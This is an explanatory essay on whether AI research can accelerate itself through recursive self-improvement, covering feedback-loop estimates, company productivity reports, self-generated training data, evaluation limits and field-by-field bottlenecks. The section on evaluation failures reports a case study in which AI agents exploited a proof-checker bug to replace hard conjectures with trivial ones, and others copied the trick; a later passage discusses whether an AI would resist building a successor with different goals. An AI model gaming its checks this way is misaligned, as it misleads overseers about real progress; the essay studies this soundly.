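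The value of *p* also depends on how researchers measure ability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, which would make *p* zero. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning. On that scale, the same progress is exponential and *p* is 1. Efficiency avoids this problem because it has a natural unit, the computing power needed for a given result. However, Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency is an explosion in the number of AI workers, which need not be more intelligent.

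### What the companies report

Leaders of AI companies already talk as if the feedback had begun. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has said we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Anthropic uses its Claude models extensively in its own research and engineering. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises an August 2026 risk report in which the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production software.

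A model can write most of the code at a company without speeding up the company's research to the same degree. In the same report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast, although its staff had estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Lines of code merged per engineer per day had also risen roughly eightfold since 2024.

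These figures may all be compatible. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 62.5% of its original time, which makes it only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already reached this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

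People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They mention a broader survey by the research organisation METR, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study that found AI made engineers less productive.

The most relevant evidence would show whether each model makes the next improvement easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes such a test. A system shows *recursive gain* if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires these gains to continue through a series of successors. The share of code that a model writes is weak evidence of such gains, since a company could automate all its coding once and then stop getting faster.

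One result comes closer to what the test requires. Anthropic compared the choices that human researchers and Claude made at decision points in AI research. A model from April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, versus 50% for models released in 2025. If such progress continues, AI will help decide which experiments to run, as well as run them faster.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

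Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It corresponds to *p* above 1, and they break it into quantities that companies could measure:

(return to research) × (response of research to ability) × (response of ability to efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so they set the return to 1.

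They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Past models suggest that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

The actual increase in productivity is hard to estimate. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right and AI made little difference at the start, productivity rose by about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling training efficiency would increase research effort by less than half, so the feedback would be too weak to sustain acceleration without more people or computing power.

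The calculation is sensitive to its inputs, however. The same paper lists another estimate that efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort produces less, which raises the threshold.

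The effect of an extra point is also changing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for AI research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models could do hardly any research. An average over the past may therefore understate how strong the feedback is now. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The estimate is best read as weak evidence that the threshold lay ahead when they made it, and as a poor guide to how far ahead.

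Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose a training process has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 100 times as efficient almost halves the total cost, but improving it further saves very little. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

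### Training data that models make for themselves

Automated research can also improve a model's training data. Genewein and colleagues count this as a form of recursive self-improvement, alongside better designs and a better division of labour among AI systems. Their main example is AlphaZero, whose search produced better moves for its network to learn from.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could do something similar. A model might spend a long time reasoning about a problem, trying several approaches and looking things up, and its successor could then learn to give the improved answer directly. Companies with millions or billions of users would have a huge supply of problems to use for this. The researchers therefore think a shortage of human text may slow progress without stopping it.

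Genewein's essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026) considers what follows AGI, meaning human-level ability across most mental work. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on the essay, he again uses AlphaZero as the example of self-improvement through data. The comparison with AlphaZero holds only where extra computation reliably leads to better answers. AlphaZero's search could work out a move's exact consequences from the rules, but a model that thinks longer about a business plan may only find better arguments for its first idea.

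### When the evaluation fails

Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the *evaluation problem*. They argue that improvement may stall or degenerate if reliable tests don't become available as fast as the systems improve. Genewein's essay makes the same point, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*.

An AI researcher can honestly mistake luck for progress. Suppose it tests 100 changes that have no real effect, and luck typically moves each result by about 0.1 points in either direction. The best of the 100 will usually seem to improve the score by about 0.25 points. Repeating the most promising experiments exposes most such flukes, but it takes more computing power.

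The problem gets worse when the systems learn to exploit the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

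The rules of logic were sound, but the program that enforced them had a fault. Benchmarks for AI research are much larger and messier than a proof checker, so they probably have more faults to exploit. Even a benchmark without bugs can measure the wrong thing. If it contains only short tasks, a change that makes a system better at short answers but worse at long projects will look like progress and be carried into the next generation.

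Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI systems create new tests, or judging the systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. New tests can keep up with fast improvement, but someone has to check that they measure general ability. Scientific progress is harder to fake, but it provides few results to learn from, and those arrive slowly.

### Waiting for the physical world

Some of the improvements AI needs are physical. An AI system might design a better chip in an afternoon, but a factory still has to make it. Genewein and colleagues write that such delays would weaken the feedback, however fast the AI researchers think. Software research would have to supply most of the acceleration in the meantime.

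They also discuss a more speculative limit, the *abstraction barrier*, which is the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern language model would be very unlikely to work its way to general relativity if it were trained on the same amount of text as now, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. If the hypothesis is right, AI systems would need to form new concepts from raw observations and test them by experiment, which might limit progress to the pace of empirical science.

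The thought experiment is evidence that even a capable thinker needs new observations. It doesn't show that models can't form concepts, because the people who wrote those texts couldn't have derived general relativity from them either. They also lacked the right mathematics and precise measurements of the planets and of light.

### Why some researchers expect a slower curve

Sceptics say that forecasters underestimate the combined effect of such obstacles. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the bottlenecks are structural, so faster model development won't remove them. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI research, with large social effects, but that progress will look more linear than exponential. It argues that adding computing power and agents also adds waste and repetition, the effect that a low *λ* describes.

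*From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, provided that the supply of work grows faster. Writing, printing and digital networks helped progress accelerate in the past by preserving results, so later researchers didn't have to repeat them. Copies of an AI system can share results even more easily. The disagreement is therefore about whether the supply of useful research grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements, and neither side has measured this well.

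Anthropic has also considered that progress might stall but, according to The Decoder, thinks this unlikely because it sees no sign of the curves flattening. That is only modest evidence, since the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

A different objection is that an AI system might not want to build a more capable successor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that the system couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals, which is the same problem people face with AI. This could matter if a system had settled goals and the freedom to act on them, but at present companies decide whether to train the next model. A system might also find a way to make sure its successor shared its goals, or care more about completing its current task than about what comes afterwards.

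### Different fields need different signals

The speed of automated research depends on how quickly and reliably AI systems can find out which ideas work. This varies so much between fields that a single value of *p* is unlikely to describe all intellectual work.

| Field | What separates better from worse | Typical wait for a result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | A proof checker or a set of tests | Seconds to hours | Choosing worthwhile problems and writing complete tests |
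| AI research | A training run and a benchmark | Hours to months | Computing power and misleading benchmarks |
| Laboratory science | A physical measurement | Hours to years | Equipment, materials and the speed of natural processes |
| Social judgement | Consequences and people's opinions | Months to decades | Disagreement about what counts as success |

Some AI research is easy to check. An automated test can immediately show whether a program runs faster, so AI can quickly improve the software that runs on chips. Testing a new network design takes longer, because its advantages may appear only in a large and expensive model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to give the largest boost to the parts of AI research that are easy to check.

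They distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. A company's models could therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient, solve famous mathematical problems and discover new materials in simulations, while progressing slowly in messier fields. This would be a dramatic change, but Good had in mind a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity.

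Social judgement is the hardest case. If an AI system recommended a new housing policy, a city would have to adopt it and wait several years to see what happened to rents and construction, and a change in interest rates in that time could hide the policy's effect. Even with perfect data, tenants and homeowners might disagree about whether the policy had succeeded. More computing power can help analyse the results, but it can't make them arrive sooner or settle whose interests should count for more.

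Progress in one field might still spread to the others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow research system could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, and these would be most valuable where examples are scarce. A plant breeder using them might need three harvests instead of ten to find a better variety of wheat, but would still have to wait for each crop to grow.
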